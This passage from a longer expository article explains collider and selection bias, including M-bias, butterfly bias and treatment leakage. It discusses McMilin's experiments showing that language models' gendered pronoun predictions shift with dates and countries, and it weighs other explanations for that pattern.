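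*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) simulates shifts of this kind and compares methods designed to learn only features whose relationship with the label is stable across sources. A simpler remedy, removing the correlation between source and label from the training data, remained a strong baseline. For the clinical notes, this would mean sampling so that drug abuse is equally common in both institutions' notes, much as the curator in the genre example evens out the share of women in each genre.

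## Why can conditioning on a variable create bias?

Back-door adjustment removes bias by holding variables fixed, but holding an additional variable fixed can create bias if that variable is a collider, a common effect of two others. Two unrelated causes can become associated among cases that share a value of their common effect.

### How a common effect links its causes

*The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2016) uses an example with 100 guests at a party. Half ate tainted food, and ten had caught flu beforehand. Everyone who ate the tainted food or had flu developed a fever, and nobody else did.

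| | Flu | No flu |
|---|---|---|
| Ate the tainted food | 5 | 45 |
| Did not eat it | 5 | 45 |

Flu is equally common in both rows, at 10%. Looking only at guests with a fever removes the 45 people in the bottom right cell. Among the remaining guests, 5 of the 50 who ate the food have flu, compared with all 5 of those who didn't, because flu is the only possible cause of fever in a guest who didn't eat the food. The association between the food and flu comes entirely from removing that cell.

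Conditioning removes bias from a common cause but creates bias when the variable is a collider. *The causal foundations of applied probability and statistics* (Greenland, 2020) reports that students easily understood associations through common causes but had backwards intuitions about colliders.

When causes only change the probability of the effect, the association can go in either direction. Let s(x, y) be the probability of selection for cases with X = x and Y = y, where each variable is 0 or 1. If X and Y are independent in the population, Nguyen and colleagues show that their odds ratio among the selected cases is

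s(1,1) × s(0,0) / [s(1,0) × s(0,1)]

Suppose careful editing and wide linking are unassociated across all web pages, which means their odds ratio is 1. If a curator admits half of the pages with both qualities and 1% of all others, the odds ratio in the corpus is 0.5 × 0.01 / (0.01 × 0.01) = 50, so carefully edited pages there are far more likely than other pages to be widely linked. If the curator instead admits half of the pages with at least one of the two qualities and 1% of the rest, the odds ratio is 0.5 × 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.02, a strong negative association. *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by Hernán and Robins, calls these "and" and "or" mechanisms. Both have the same causal graph, so the graph shows that there is a bias but not its direction.

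Nguyen and colleagues give an example using hospital figures adapted from the statistician Joseph Berkson. In a population of ten million, 3% of people have an inflamed gallbladder, whether or not they have diabetes. In one hospital sample, the rate was 4.9% among diabetics and 3.3% among other patients. With different admission rates, it was 5.4% among diabetics and 5.7% among other patients.

### A collection of biographies

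Consider an invented collection of biographies covering an early and a late period. Each period has 10,000 men and 10,000 women who could have entered it, so period and gender are independent in the population. Both affect entry:

```
Period  →  Entry into the collection  ←  Gender
```

| Period | Men who enter | Women who enter | Women's share of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 900 (9%) | 100 (1%) | 10% |
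| Late | 900 (9%) | 600 (6%) | 40% |

Period predicts gender in the collection, with an odds ratio of 0.06 × 0.09 / (0.09 × 0.01) = 6, but not in the population. A language model trained on these biographies would learn to give "she" a higher probability after a late date than after an early one. This would accurately describe the collection, but it would be wrong to conclude that the share of women in the population had risen or that the date affects gender. A larger collection with the same entry rates would have the same shares of women, 10% and 40%.

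Using a finished corpus conditions on entry into it, without anyone having to decide to do so. Greenland argues that realistic causal graphs for studies of people should always include a node for selection. Training a language model also conditions on selection, which is the starting point for McMilin's experiments on dates and pronouns in *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (2022).

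Random assignment doesn't prevent this bias if selection happens afterwards. *Causal Inference* describes an imaginary trial in which 30 people eat wasabi with their meals and 30 don't, and 17 in each group die within a year. People with heart disease drop out more often, and so do people in the wasabi group. The investigator sees only those who stay. Among them, 4 of 9 wasabi eaters die (44%), compared with 11 of 22 others (50%), so wasabi appears to lower the risk of death. A chatbot tester could make the same mistake by assigning names to prompts at random and then discarding every refusal. If the name and the topic both affect refusals, the remaining prompts may cover different topics for different names.

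### When selection creates no association

Suppose 18% of men and 2% of women enter the collection in the late period, while the early rates stay at 9% and 1%. The late entries now include 1,800 men and 200 women, so women make up 10% of entries in both periods. Period and gender still affect entry, and the data still contain only those who entered, but period no longer predicts gender.

Within a period, the odds that an entrant is a woman equal the odds in the population multiplied by women's entry rate and divided by men's. If the entry rate is a function of period times a function of gender, a(period) × b(gender), the first function cancels:

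a(period) × b(woman) / [a(period) × b(man)] = b(woman) / b(man)

The ratio is then the same in every period. Equal increases in percentage points don't keep it constant. If both rates rose by 5 points between the early and late periods, to 14% for men and 6% for women, women would make up 30% of late entries.

Entry rates multiply when a biography has to pass two independent tests, one affected only by period and the other only by gender. For example, the source documents might have to survive, and then an editor with the same preference for men in both periods might have to choose the person. *Causal Inference* derives the exception from a similar case, in which patients survive only if they escape several unrelated causes of death. The exception fails if period or gender affects both tests, or if the tests share some other cause. In the original biography example, women's chances rose sixfold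 while men's stayed the same, as might happen if editors' attitudes to women changed.

The exception applies only to the selected cases. With late rates of 18% and 2%, women make up 52% of the people left out in the early period and 54% in the late one, so gender and period are associated among them. *Causal Inference* notes that an association always remains for at least one value of the collider. McMilin's *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (2022) predicts an association "for all but trivial special cases". Successive independent filters are not a trivial design, but to know that the rates multiply, a corpus builder would need entry rates for everyone who might have been included.

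Conditioning on a descendant of the collider has a similar effect, because the descendant carries information about the collider. If a corpus contains a random half of the original collection and nothing else, women's shares are still 10% and 40%. If it also includes 1% of the people outside the collection, from other websites, the shares become 22% and 42%. The association is weaker because being in the corpus is imperfect evidence of having been in the collection. The exception also no longer holds when the corpus includes this 1%. With late entry rates of 18% and 2%, women would make up 22% of early cases in the corpus and 17% of late ones.

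### M-bias and butterfly bias

A collider can also come before the supposed cause, where it looks like an ordinary confounder. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a formal tone affects how many clicks an article gets, and the data include the section of the website where each article appeared:

```
Formal tone  ←  Author's training  →  Section  ←  Topic's popularity  →  Clicks
```

Section is associated with both tone and clicks, and it is not a descendant of tone. But it is a collider, so the path through it is blocked unless the analyst adjusts for section. Adjusting for section alone opens the path and causes an error called M-bias, after the shape of the graph when the two outer causes are drawn at the top. The second condition of the back-door criterion rules out this adjustment because it leaves a back-door path open.

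Section may also be a confounder. If each section has its own house style and its own amount of traffic, the graph gains a second path:

```
Formal tone  ←  Section  →  Clicks
```

In this butterfly structure, not adjusting for section leaves the confounding in place, but adjusting for it opens the longer path. Adjusting for section together with either the author's training or the topic's popularity blocks both paths. If neither of those was recorded, the analyst has to judge which bias is smaller.

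The statisticians Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, calculated both biases for linear relationships, with all variables scaled to a variance of 1 and no true effect. Let a and b be the strengths of the arrows from training to tone and section, and c and d those from popularity to section and clicks. Adjusting for section in the pure M-structure gives a bias of

−abcd / (1 − (ab)²)

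The bias is −0.0016 if all four strengths are 0.2, −0.008 if they are 0.3, and −0.32 if they are 0.7. In the butterfly structure with all six arrows at 0.2, the bias is 0.056 without adjustment and −0.0017 with adjustment. Confounding through section involves the product of only two strengths, whereas M-bias involves the product of four.

Ding and Miratrix concluded that adjusting for every variable that precedes the cause is reasonable except in extreme cases. They also doubted that exact M-structures are common. In a well-known example about smoking and lung cancer, seat-belt use is a collider between attitudes to social norms, which affect smoking, and attitudes to health, which affect cancer risk. But income and family background probably influence both attitudes, and attitudes to health probably influence smoking too. Either of these influences would probably cause some confounding,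 which adjusting for seat-belt use can reduce.

Pearl (2015), in *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, accepted the formulas but rejected the conclusion. If the two outer causes have a correlation of ρ, leaving the collider out produces a confounding bias of about adρ, and M-bias should be judged against that. When all the strengths and ρ are between 0.2 and 0.3, M-bias is 20% to 30% as large as the confounding bias. For values of 0.6 to 0.7, Pearl gives 94% to 137%, but the formula yields 69% to 92%. Even by the lower figures, the two biases are comparable when the relationships are strong. The biases partly cancel if bcρ is positive and reinforce each other if it is negative.

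In *Reply to Professor Pearl's Comment* (2015), Ding and Miratrix agreed that M-bias is likely to be large in nearly deterministic systems or when bcρ is negative, but they considered both situations unusual in the social sciences. For bcρ to be negative, two positively related causes would have to affect the collider in opposite directions, and they found no such case in the published examples they examined.

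Thoemmes (2015), in *M-bias, Butterfly Bias, and Butterfly Bias with Correlated Causes*, then calculated the biases for millions of combinations of positive and negative strengths:

| Structure | Adjustment reduces bias by more than 0.05 | Difference within 0.05 | Adjustment increases bias by more than 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-structure with correlated causes | 6% | 81% | 13% |
| Butterfly | 62.5% | 32.5% | 5% |
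| Butterfly with correlated causes | 50% | 41% | 9% |

The percentages are shares of hypothetical combinations, not the chances of meeting each case in practice. They support Ding and Miratrix's view of butterfly structures and Pearl's view of M-structures with correlated causes. When adjustment increased the bias by more than 0.05, the average increase was 2.42 in the last structure and 0.17 in the plain butterfly. The formula divides by one minus the squared correlation between the collider and the supposed cause, so the bias can become very large when the two are almost perfectly correlated.

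Bias from conditioning is a particular concern with text because an embedding of a whole document can predict the document's tone almost perfectly. An analyst who adjusts for such an embedding may be working in the nearly deterministic conditions that Ding and Miratrix set aside as rare.

### Collider bias and selection bias

Collider bias and selection bias are the same thing in the biography example, but each can occur without the other. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review of methods that use text to remove confounding, gives an example where musical talent and high grades both help students win scholarships. Even if a university has complete records for every student, so that no selection has occurred, an analyst who controls for scholarships in a regression will make talent and grades look negatively related.

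Greenland gives a case of selection bias without a collider. Ethnicity affects whether people answer a survey and also how they intend to vote:

```
In the survey  ←  Ethnicity  →  Voting intention
```

The survey's estimate of a candidate's support is wrong because the survey contains the wrong mix of people. In the same way, an estimate of how common "he" is on the web can be wrong if the corpus contains too many sports pages.

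This kind of selection can also distort an effect. *Invited Commentary* (Hernán, 2017) gives two conditions for this when selection depends on a variable that influences the outcome but is independent of the cause. The cause must affect the outcome, and that variable's relationship with the outcome must differ across levels of the cause. In the earlier example of leadership words, the average effect of gender changed with the mixture of genres if the effect was larger in business texts than in family texts. But if gender affected nobody's choice of words, changing the mixture of genres could not make it appear to have an effect, whereas conditioning on a collider could.

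The terms overlap because Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A structural approach to selection bias*, traced the selection biases they examined to conditioning on a common effect, and many later writers defined selection bias that way. *Retrieving the Baby* (2026) argues for a broader definition that also covers selection that hides a correlation. For example, some diseases occur only in people with a Y chromosome, and a sample made up only of such people can't reveal that correlation.

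### Text as a collider

A text can be a collider even if the corpus is complete. *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference* (2022) considers documents written after a treatment:

```
Treatment  →  Text  ←  Unrecorded cause  →  Outcome
```

For example, a doctor's note may reflect both the treatment and the patient's frailty, which also affects recovery. An analyst might adjust for the note because it contains information about frailty, but doing so can also create an association between treatment and frailty.

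Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, apply similar reasoning to scores that a language model assigns to text. They studied submissions to the European Commission's consultation on regulating AI. In their graph, a stakeholder's concern about safety and concern about explainability both shape the submission, and the score is a descendant of it:

```
Safety concern  →  Submission  ←  Explainability concern
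Submission  →  Model's score
```

Holding the score fixed could therefore distort the relationship between the two concerns. This part of the paper is an argument from the graph.

The measurements instead address whether the scores match what stakeholders report about themselves. Of 857 submissions, 348 came with survey answers on the same topics. The model Qwen3.5 rated every submission from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, rights and explainability. Five runs gave almost identical ratings, with agreement above 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the ratings' correlations with the survey answers were only 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability. Relative to other stakeholders, business associations expressed much more concern in their submissions than in the survey, while public authorities expressed less.

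Part of the mismatch came from the instructions. The model had to judge whether a text discussed safety risks, while the survey asked how concerned the stakeholder was. When Batzdorfer and Santagiustina asked the model to predict the survey answers instead, the correlations were still only 0.05 to 0.16.

The study did not test for collider bias. Its main estimate of the link between safety concern and support for explainability uses survey answers for both and controls for characteristics of the organization, but not for text scores. On average, stakeholders with high safety concern rated explainability 1.39 points higher. A later analysis divides the stakeholders into three groups by the gap between their text scores and their survey answers. Because safety concern and support for explainability both affect that gap, this analysis conditions on a common effect. The estimates within the groups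 were 1.17, 0.82 and 1.25. All three are below 1.39, which is consistent with conditioning on the gap weakening the association, but they are too uncertain to rule out chance.

The weak correlations also limit how much collider bias a single score could cause. The model's rights score, for example, had correlations of 0.13 with surveyed safety concern and 0.16 with surveyed explainability concern. If those two concerns were unrelated, holding the score fixed would give them a correlation of only about −0.02 in a linear model. The true correlation could be stronger, because survey answers are also imperfect measures of attitudes. For a researcher who uses such a score as a control, the more immediate risk is that it barely measures the attitude and leaves most of the confounding in place. A score that tracked both attitudes closely would measure each better but could cause much more collider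 bias.

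## What do dates and gendered pronouns show about selection in training text?

Emily McMilin, an independent researcher, looked for signs of selection in the predictions of trained language models. The work appears in *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (2022), *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (2022) and *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (2024). The basic test is to put a year or a country into a sentence that gives no clue to a person's gender, then check whether the probabilities of "he" and "she" change. In many of the models, female pronouns became more likely as the year approached the present, although women were about half of the population throughout. It is harder to show that selection caused this pattern, because other features of the training text can also link dates with pronouns.

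### The hypothesis

*Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* gives the example of guessing a person's gender from their birth year. For a random person born in 1801, "man" and "woman" are about equally likely to be right. If the person has a Wikipedia page, "man" is the better guess, because few women of that period had the chance to become well known. The odds are more even for someone with a page who was born in 2001. A person can distinguish between these two questions, but a model trained only on text about people who were written about may use the date as evidence of gender in every context.

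McMilin's graph calls the date or place W, gender G and access to resources Z:

```
Date or place (W)  →  Access to resources (Z)  ←  Gender (G)
Access to resources (Z)  →  Entry into the corpus
```

Access is a collider of date and gender, and entry into the corpus is a descendant of access. Date and gender therefore become associated among the people in the corpus, as in the invented collection of biographies. The corpus has no column or label for access.

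Wikipedia has far more biographies of men than of women. Yunus, Chen and Demartini (2025), in *Exploring Wikipedia Gender Diversity Over Time*, put women's share of the biographies in English at around 17%, after 20 years of steady growth. Klein and Konieczny (2015), in *Gender Gap Through Time and Space*, examined data on 2.56 million people with entries in any language and found that coverage of women improved over historical time. They attribute the male majority to women's lesser access to positions that bring fame and to a preference among Wikipedia's mostly male editors for writing about men.

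Only the first cause matches McMilin's Z. Klein and Konieczny assume that the editors' preference is equally strong for every period, but note that nobody had measured it. If they are right, the preference changes the odds by the same factor at every date, so it cannot create a trend by itself. The trend must then come from access or something else that changed over time. If editors are instead more even-handed about recent people than historical ones, their preference also contributes to the trend.

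### The masked gender task

McMilin calls the test the masked gender task. A typical sentence is "In 1953, ___ was a teenager", and the model has to fill the gap. The sentences vary the verb ("was", "is", "will become") and the stage of life ("a child", "a kid", "an adult"), but mention only that a person exists at some time or place. They leave out old age because women outnumber men among the elderly in many countries. The first paper used 36 sentences for each date or place, and the later papers used 60. The years run from 1801 to 2001, or to 2011 in the first paper. The 20 places are the bottom ten and top ten countries in the World Economic Forum's 2021 ranking of equality between women and men, from Afghanistan to Iceland.

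For each sentence, McMilin took the model's five most likely words and added up the probabilities of the female ones and the male ones. The averages over all the sentences for a given year or country form the points of a graph, with a straight line fitted through them. *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* reports these slopes, in percentage points per step along the list of years or countries, with the correlation coefficient in brackets:

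| Model | Dates, female words | Dates, male words | Countries, female words | Countries, male words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.235 (0.83) | −0.016 (−0.12) | 0.381 (0.48) | −0.589 (−0.70) |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.149 (0.76) | −0.055 (−0.29) | 0.277 (0.72) | −0.247 (−0.53) |
| BERT-base, further trained on biographies | 0.558 (0.93) | −0.558 (−0.93) | 0.817 (0.76) | −0.817 (−0.76) |

The signs of the slopes fit the hypothesis in every row. Female words become more likely in later years and in countries with more equality, and male words become less likely. But the date has little effect on male words for the two unmodified models. One reason is that these models can also fill the gap with a word that has no gender, and both male and female words gained probability after 2000. The raw slopes therefore combine how likely the model is to use any gendered word with how likely that word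 is to be male or female. The further-trained model was limited to two genders, so its slopes mirror each other and are not directly comparable with the others.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) put years from 1900 to 2250 into 12 sentence patterns, each in the past and present tense. In every model tested, the probability of both tenses rose as the year approached the end of the training data, then dropped sharply. The year alone can make a whole sentence more or less likely, which is another reason to measure the share of female words among all gendered words rather than their raw probability.

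The correlation coefficients also make the effect look stronger than it would in a single sentence. Each point averages dozens of sentences, which removes most of the variation between them. The country list includes only the two extremes of the ranking, which tends to raise a correlation. However, McMilin copied the list unchanged from its source, so the order of the countries was not chosen to fit the results.

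### Subreddit names

The first paper also contains the closest thing to a test of the mechanism. McMilin suggested that the moderation and community of a subreddit, a forum on the discussion site Reddit, can discourage women or men from taking part even if its topic has nothing to do with gender. Participation would then be a form of selection. Each test sentence ended with a subreddit's name, as in "___ is a kid. gifs." The subreddits were ordered from the smallest share of female commenters to the largest.

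RoBERTa's training text included all of BERT's sources and several more. One of the added sources, OpenWebText, consists of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved. McMilin therefore predicted a correlation for RoBERTa and none for BERT. For RoBERTa-large, the slope was 0.071 for female words (correlation 0.34) and −0.074 for male words (correlation −0.30). For BERT-large, the slope was 0.006 for female words (correlation 0.05) and 0.016 for male words (correlation 0.07).

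This result is more informative than the date slopes because the hypothesis predicted a difference between two models that might not have appeared. RoBERTa does not seem more sensitive to context in general, since three of its four slopes for dates and countries were shallower than BERT's. If the everyday meanings of names such as "nfl" and "relationships" had been enough to produce the correlation, BERT should have shown it too.

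But the comparison involves only one pair of models, which also differ in how much text they learned from and how long they trained. OpenWebText contains pages linked from Reddit, not Reddit's own discussions, so McMilin could only conjecture that it mentions the forums. Most importantly, exposure to text about Reddit explains where RoBERTa learned the association, not how the association arose. Men may join a football forum because more men follow football:

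```
Gender  →  Interest in the topic  →  Forum
```

This graph has no collider, but a model trained on the resulting text would still link the forum's name with men. McMilin acknowledged that many of the names were not gender-neutral and asked for more robust testing. The later papers leave subreddits out for this reason.

### Model size and later training

The second paper compared the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa and found no clear effect of size. *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* extended the test to models ranging from BERT-base to GPT-3, which has about a thousand times as many parameters. It also covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose size OpenAI had not published. Size still had relatively little influence on the slopes. They changed most with two kinds of post-training, supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback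 (RLHF). McMilin suggests that the small datasets used at these stages may be responsible.

These models also differed in training data and design, which could hide a real effect of size. Comparing models within one family reduces this problem. *SPAGBias* (2026) made that comparison for a different bias, the association of types of places with men or women, and found it consistently stronger in the larger models.

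The slopes also depend on how much probability a model gives to gendered pronouns. BART and UL2, which were trained on several kinds of gap-filling tasks, had the shallowest slopes. McMilin speculates that more varied training makes a model less dependent on accidental clues, but also points out that these models gave gendered pronouns low probabilities overall. If a model gives "he" and "she" a combined probability of 10%, its female line cannot rise by more than 10 percentage points. This limit also complicates the comparison of post-training stages, because a model trained to follow instructions may give gendered pronouns more probability when a prompt asks for one.

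The GPT models needed an instruction in the prompt, such as "The gendered pronoun missing in this sentence", followed by the sentence and "is". BERT and RoBERTa showed similar correlations without any instruction, so the prompt's wording cannot be the whole explanation. But wording can still change the results. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models favour "they" more and "he" less when prompts contain instructions and mention gender.

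### Why the text has to leave gender open

McMilin calls the task in these sentences unspecified, because nothing in the text determines the pronoun. In a well-specified task, the text does determine the answer, as in "the man said that he". An underspecified task combines both kinds. The grammar of "In 1953, ___ was a teenager" shows that a person belongs in the gap, but not the person's gender. McMilin claims that a model relies on a clue such as the date when it has no better one.

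A toy model illustrates the claim with numbers in place of words. W and G are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 5 and 10. X represents the text, Y the pronoun and each ε a separate random disturbance with a standard deviation of 1:

- A case enters the dataset if W + G + ε₁ > 20, which admits about 4% of cases.
- X = W + γG + ε₂
- Y = γX + G + ε₃

The switch γ is 0 if the task is unspecified and 1 if it is well-specified. With γ = 0, X contains no information about G and has no effect on Y. The equations then give these results:

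| | All cases: correlation of X and Y | Selected cases: correlation | All cases: slope of Y on X | Selected cases: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecified (γ = 0) | 0 | −0.66 | 0 | −0.80 |
| Well-specified (γ = 1) | 0.97 | 0.85 | 1.79 | 1.76 |

In the unspecified case, selection creates a strong association between X and Y, which are otherwise unrelated. A case with a low W can enter the sample only if its G is high, so X, which rises with W, becomes negatively related to Y, which rises with G. In the well-specified case, the slope hardly changes, because X carries G itself and affects Y directly. The correlation falls mainly because the selected cases cover a narrower range of values. These figures depend on the chosen equations, and the negative sign is not evidence about real dates. The toy model shows that selection can produce McMilin's pattern, but it does not show that selection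 did produce it.

An earlier version of the third paper, *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (2022), gives the general argument. The model learns from selected text, so it estimates P(G | X, selected), and selection has made W informative about G. If the rest of the sentence has no connection with gender, X is informative about G only through the date it mentions, and the prediction reduces to P(G | W) in the corpus. If the sentence identifies the person's gender, the prediction does not reduce this way, because X remains informative after W is known.

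In the invented collection of biographies, women made up 10% of the early entries and 40% of the late ones, so a model given only the period should assign "she" a probability 30 points higher for late entries. If the sentence also contains a clue, such as "the man", that is a thousand times as likely to accompany a man as a woman, the odds of a woman fall from 1:9 to 1:9,000 in the early period and from 2:3 to 2:3,000 in the late one. The probabilities are then about 0.01% and 0.07%, so the clue reduces the effect of the date from 30 points to 0.06.

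This calculation does not depend on the source of the 30-point gap. Any association between dates and gender in the corpus would have a large effect on unspecified sentences and almost none on well-specified ones. The contrast supports McMilin's account of when the bias appears, but it does not help determine whether selection or something else put the association into the text.

### Using the bias as a detector

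McMilin argues that the selection can't be undone from the text alone, and proposes using its effect as a warning. If changing the date in a sentence shifts the model's pronoun prediction, the sentence probably doesn't specify gender, and the model's choice of "he" or "she" is unreliable. A program could then use a neutral pronoun or look up the person's gender.

The test material came from Winogender, an existing set of sentences about 60 occupations. Each sentence also mentions a second person, called "someone" or a word such as "the patient", and none of the originals settles the gender of the pronoun. McMilin therefore added versions in which the second person is "the man" or "the woman". Two of the added sentences, with a gap in place of the pronoun, are

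- "The doctor told the man that ___ would be on vacation next week."
- "The doctor told the man that ___ would be at risk without the vaccination."

The gap refers to the doctor in the first sentence, whose gender is unknown, and to the man in the second. The extended set has 480 sentences, of which 120 are well-specified. Each sentence in the set began with an early date in one run and a late date in the other, both between 1901 and 2016. The method classified a sentence as unspecified if the probability of the gendered pronouns changed by more than 0.5 percentage points. With RoBERTa-large, the probability changed by 14.0 points for the first example and 0.1 for the second, so the model did more than react to the word "man".

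Three quarters of the sentences are unspecified, so a method that always answered "unspecified" would be right 75% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the success rates for the two kinds of sentence, so guessing scores 50%. The last column covers 144 simplified sentences that mention only one person, such as "The female engineer said that ___ would need more time to complete the project."

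| Model | Unspecified sentences detected | Well-specified sentences recognized | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy, simplified sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 77% | 60% | 69% | 56% |
| RoBERTa-large | 79% | 89% | 84% | 57% |
| GPT-3 | 69% | 52% | 60% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5, supervised fine-tuning | 74% | 95% | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5, RLHF | 71% | 74% | 73% | 91% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 74% | 67% | 64% |
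| GPT-4 | 24% | 100% | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-4 Turbo Preview | 47% | 93% | 70% | 86% |

The good results are uneven. RoBERTa-large is among the best models on the original sentences but close to chance on the simplified ones, which should be easier. McMilin has no explanation for this. With GPT-4, the method never misclassified a well-specified sentence, but it missed about three quarters of the unspecified ones. McMilin suggests that Winogender may have been in the later models' training data, which could have weakened the effect of the date. McMilin also chose the 0.5-point threshold for convenience and did not tune it, and a lower one might detect more of the unspecified sentences with GPT-4.

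The method also works only if the model has the bias linking dates to gender. This link was stronger in GPT-4 Turbo Preview than in GPT-4, and detection improved accordingly. If a model's pronouns did not depend on the date at all, every sentence would look well-specified. Detection can fail for a similar reason when an occupation has a strong stereotype. In the earlier version of the paper, the method more often missed unspecified sentences about occupations with very few or very many women, and McMilin speculates that the occupation's influence on the pronoun overwhelmed that of the date. A warning about stereotypes would be especially useful for these sentences.

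### Other explanations for the slopes

An ordinary confounder could produce the same slopes. Genre affects both the years a text mentions and the people it describes:

```
Year in the text  ←  Genre  →  Pronoun
```

Suppose that 10% of the gendered pronouns in military history and 50% of those in family stories are female, whatever the year. If military history supplies 80% of the pronouns near "1850" and 30% of those near "1990", and family stories supply the rest, the female share rises from 18% to 38%. Although the year and the pronoun's gender are unrelated within each genre, a model trained on the mixture would still learn to predict more female pronouns for later years, and this trend would appear in its results on the masked gender task.

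McMilin further trained a model on Wikipedia biographies, and its results are some evidence that genre is not the only explanation. All of the additional training text belonged to one genre, yet the model's predictions still followed the date closely, with a correlation of 0.93. But if later biographies include more actors and fewer generals, occupation could have the same role as genre in the example. BERT and RoBERTa had also learned from many kinds of text before this step, so their own slopes may have several sources.

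Habits of language are another candidate. English writers long used "he" for a person of unknown gender, and this became less common in the late twentieth century. Older texts mention older dates, so a model could learn to put "he" after "1850" even from a corpus that covered women and men equally. Here time affects the wording directly, without any selection of people:

```
Year in the text  ←  Period of writing  →  Use of "he" for anyone
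```

*Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) compares the genders in answers from models fine-tuned on books from different decades. This design could help to separate the effect of the year in a sentence from the effect of the period of writing. Giving each model the same list of years would show whether its answers still vary with the year when the period of writing is constant.

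A year might also affect pronouns through its general associations. *Guilt by Association* (2026) gave nine models an opening sentence that mentioned a concept associated with women or men, then asked for a person's likely gender. Even when the person had no active involvement with the concept, female-associated concepts raised the share of female answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over all concepts, this indirect mention had 73% of the effect of a direct one. If models associate "1914" with war, the year could make "he" more likely in the same way, even if the models have learned nothing about which people Wikipedia includes.

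These explanations are compatible, and they lead to the same prediction, which McMilin tested. To tell them apart, a researcher would need either women's share of mentions for each year within each genre or a model retrained on a corpus in which that share was the same at every date. Such retraining should nearly eliminate the slope if unequal entry is the main cause, but leave much of it if the cause is the general use of "he". McMilin had neither the models' full training histories nor a retrained model, so the slopes establish an association in the predictions, but its cause is still an inference.

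### Which population counts?

McMilin calls the correlations spurious because they don't hold in the "real-world target domain", where women and men exist in roughly equal numbers at all times and places. This reasoning works for a question about a random child in 1850, but not for every sentence in the test. Saudi Arabia, one of the 20 countries, has many more adult men than women because of its migrant workforce, so a probability of "he" above one half is correct for a random adult there.

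The appropriate population also depends on how the model is used. For someone completing a Wikipedia biography of a person living in 1850, a high probability of "he" is an accurate prediction about Wikipedia. McMilin accepts that the correlations may be predictive for Wikipedia entries or Reddit commenters, but objects to applying them to people in general. On this view, the model errs by failing to recognize which population the sentence refers to. "In 1953, ___ was a teenager" does not specify a population, since it could open a biography, a novel or a census report.

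Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, surveyed 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria about who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks, then tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.1. When asked the survey question directly, the five general-purpose models gave answers that correlated with local responses at 0.81 on average. When asked to write a video, podcast or film about someone in the same role, the eight models shifted towards men by 0.72 points on a scale from −2 to +2. The proportion of men was close to the roughly 75% that earlier studies found in film and television.

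The same model can therefore match people's beliefs about their country in one format and the cast of a typical film in another. The language of the prompt also matters. With English prompts, the shift was much smaller outside the United States and not statistically significant, but it was significant with prompts in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili. All of McMilin's country sentences were in English, so we may not be able to infer much from them about how a model treats the same countries in their own languages.

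### Models from 2025 and 2026

The newest model in McMilin's papers is GPT-4 Turbo Preview, tested in February 2024, when OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-3 and the two early GPT-3.5 versions. There appears to be no published rerun of the date test on models from 2025 or 2026. The overall gender balance of models' output has probably changed. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) had ten newer models write stories about people in 106 occupations, and typically between 65% and more than 80% of the characters were women. A model can favour women overall and still favour them more for 1990 than for 1850, so this result doesn't show whether newer models still have the slope.

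The closest recent experiment changes a different kind of irrelevant context. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT OSS 20B and Gemma 3, to choose "she" or "he" in sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that ___ had completed the repair." In some prompts, they first added a sentence that mentioned the customer's car and used "her" or "his" for the customer. The customer's gender is not evidence of the mechanic's, but "her" made all five models more likely to choose "she" for the mechanic. In most cases, the models' choices also stopped following common stereotypes about the role when this sentence was present.

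So irrelevant context still affects which pronouns more recent models choose. But the shifts were much smaller when Kumar and colleagues used an unrelated opening sentence without pronouns. A bare year is more like that neutral sentence than like the word "her", so its effect on these models could be small. A new date test would also need to count "they", since McMilin found that the GPT-4 models used neutral pronouns more than their predecessors did. If the rate of "she" didn't change with the date, the model might no longer link dates with gender, or it might only have stopped choosing between "he" and "she".

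## What would have to be recorded to undo the selection?

Suppose McMilin is right that unequal access to resources put the link between dates and pronouns into the corpus. The causal graph then determines which additional data would remove that link. *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* contains this graph:

```
Date or place (W)  →  Access to resources (Z)  ←  Gender (G)
W  →  Text (X)  ←  Z
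X  →  Pronoun (Y)  ←  G
Z  →  Entry into the corpus (S)
```

Date and access shape a person's life, and therefore the text about it. Gender affects the pronoun but has no arrow to the text, because the masked gender task hides every gendered word. The text affects the pronoun because the context determines whom the pronoun refers to.

### Adjustment sets before selection

Imagine a corpus with a text about everyone, so that selection plays no part. Two back-door paths connect the text with the pronoun:

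- X ← Z ← G → Y
- X ← W → Z ← G → Y

Access is the middle of a chain on the shorter path and a collider on the longer one, so conditioning on it blocks the shorter path and opens the longer one.

| Variables held fixed | Shorter path | Longer path | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Open | Blocked | No |
| G | Blocked | Blocked | Yes |
| W | Open | Blocked | No |
| Z | Blocked | Open | No |
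| Z and W | Blocked | Blocked | Yes |

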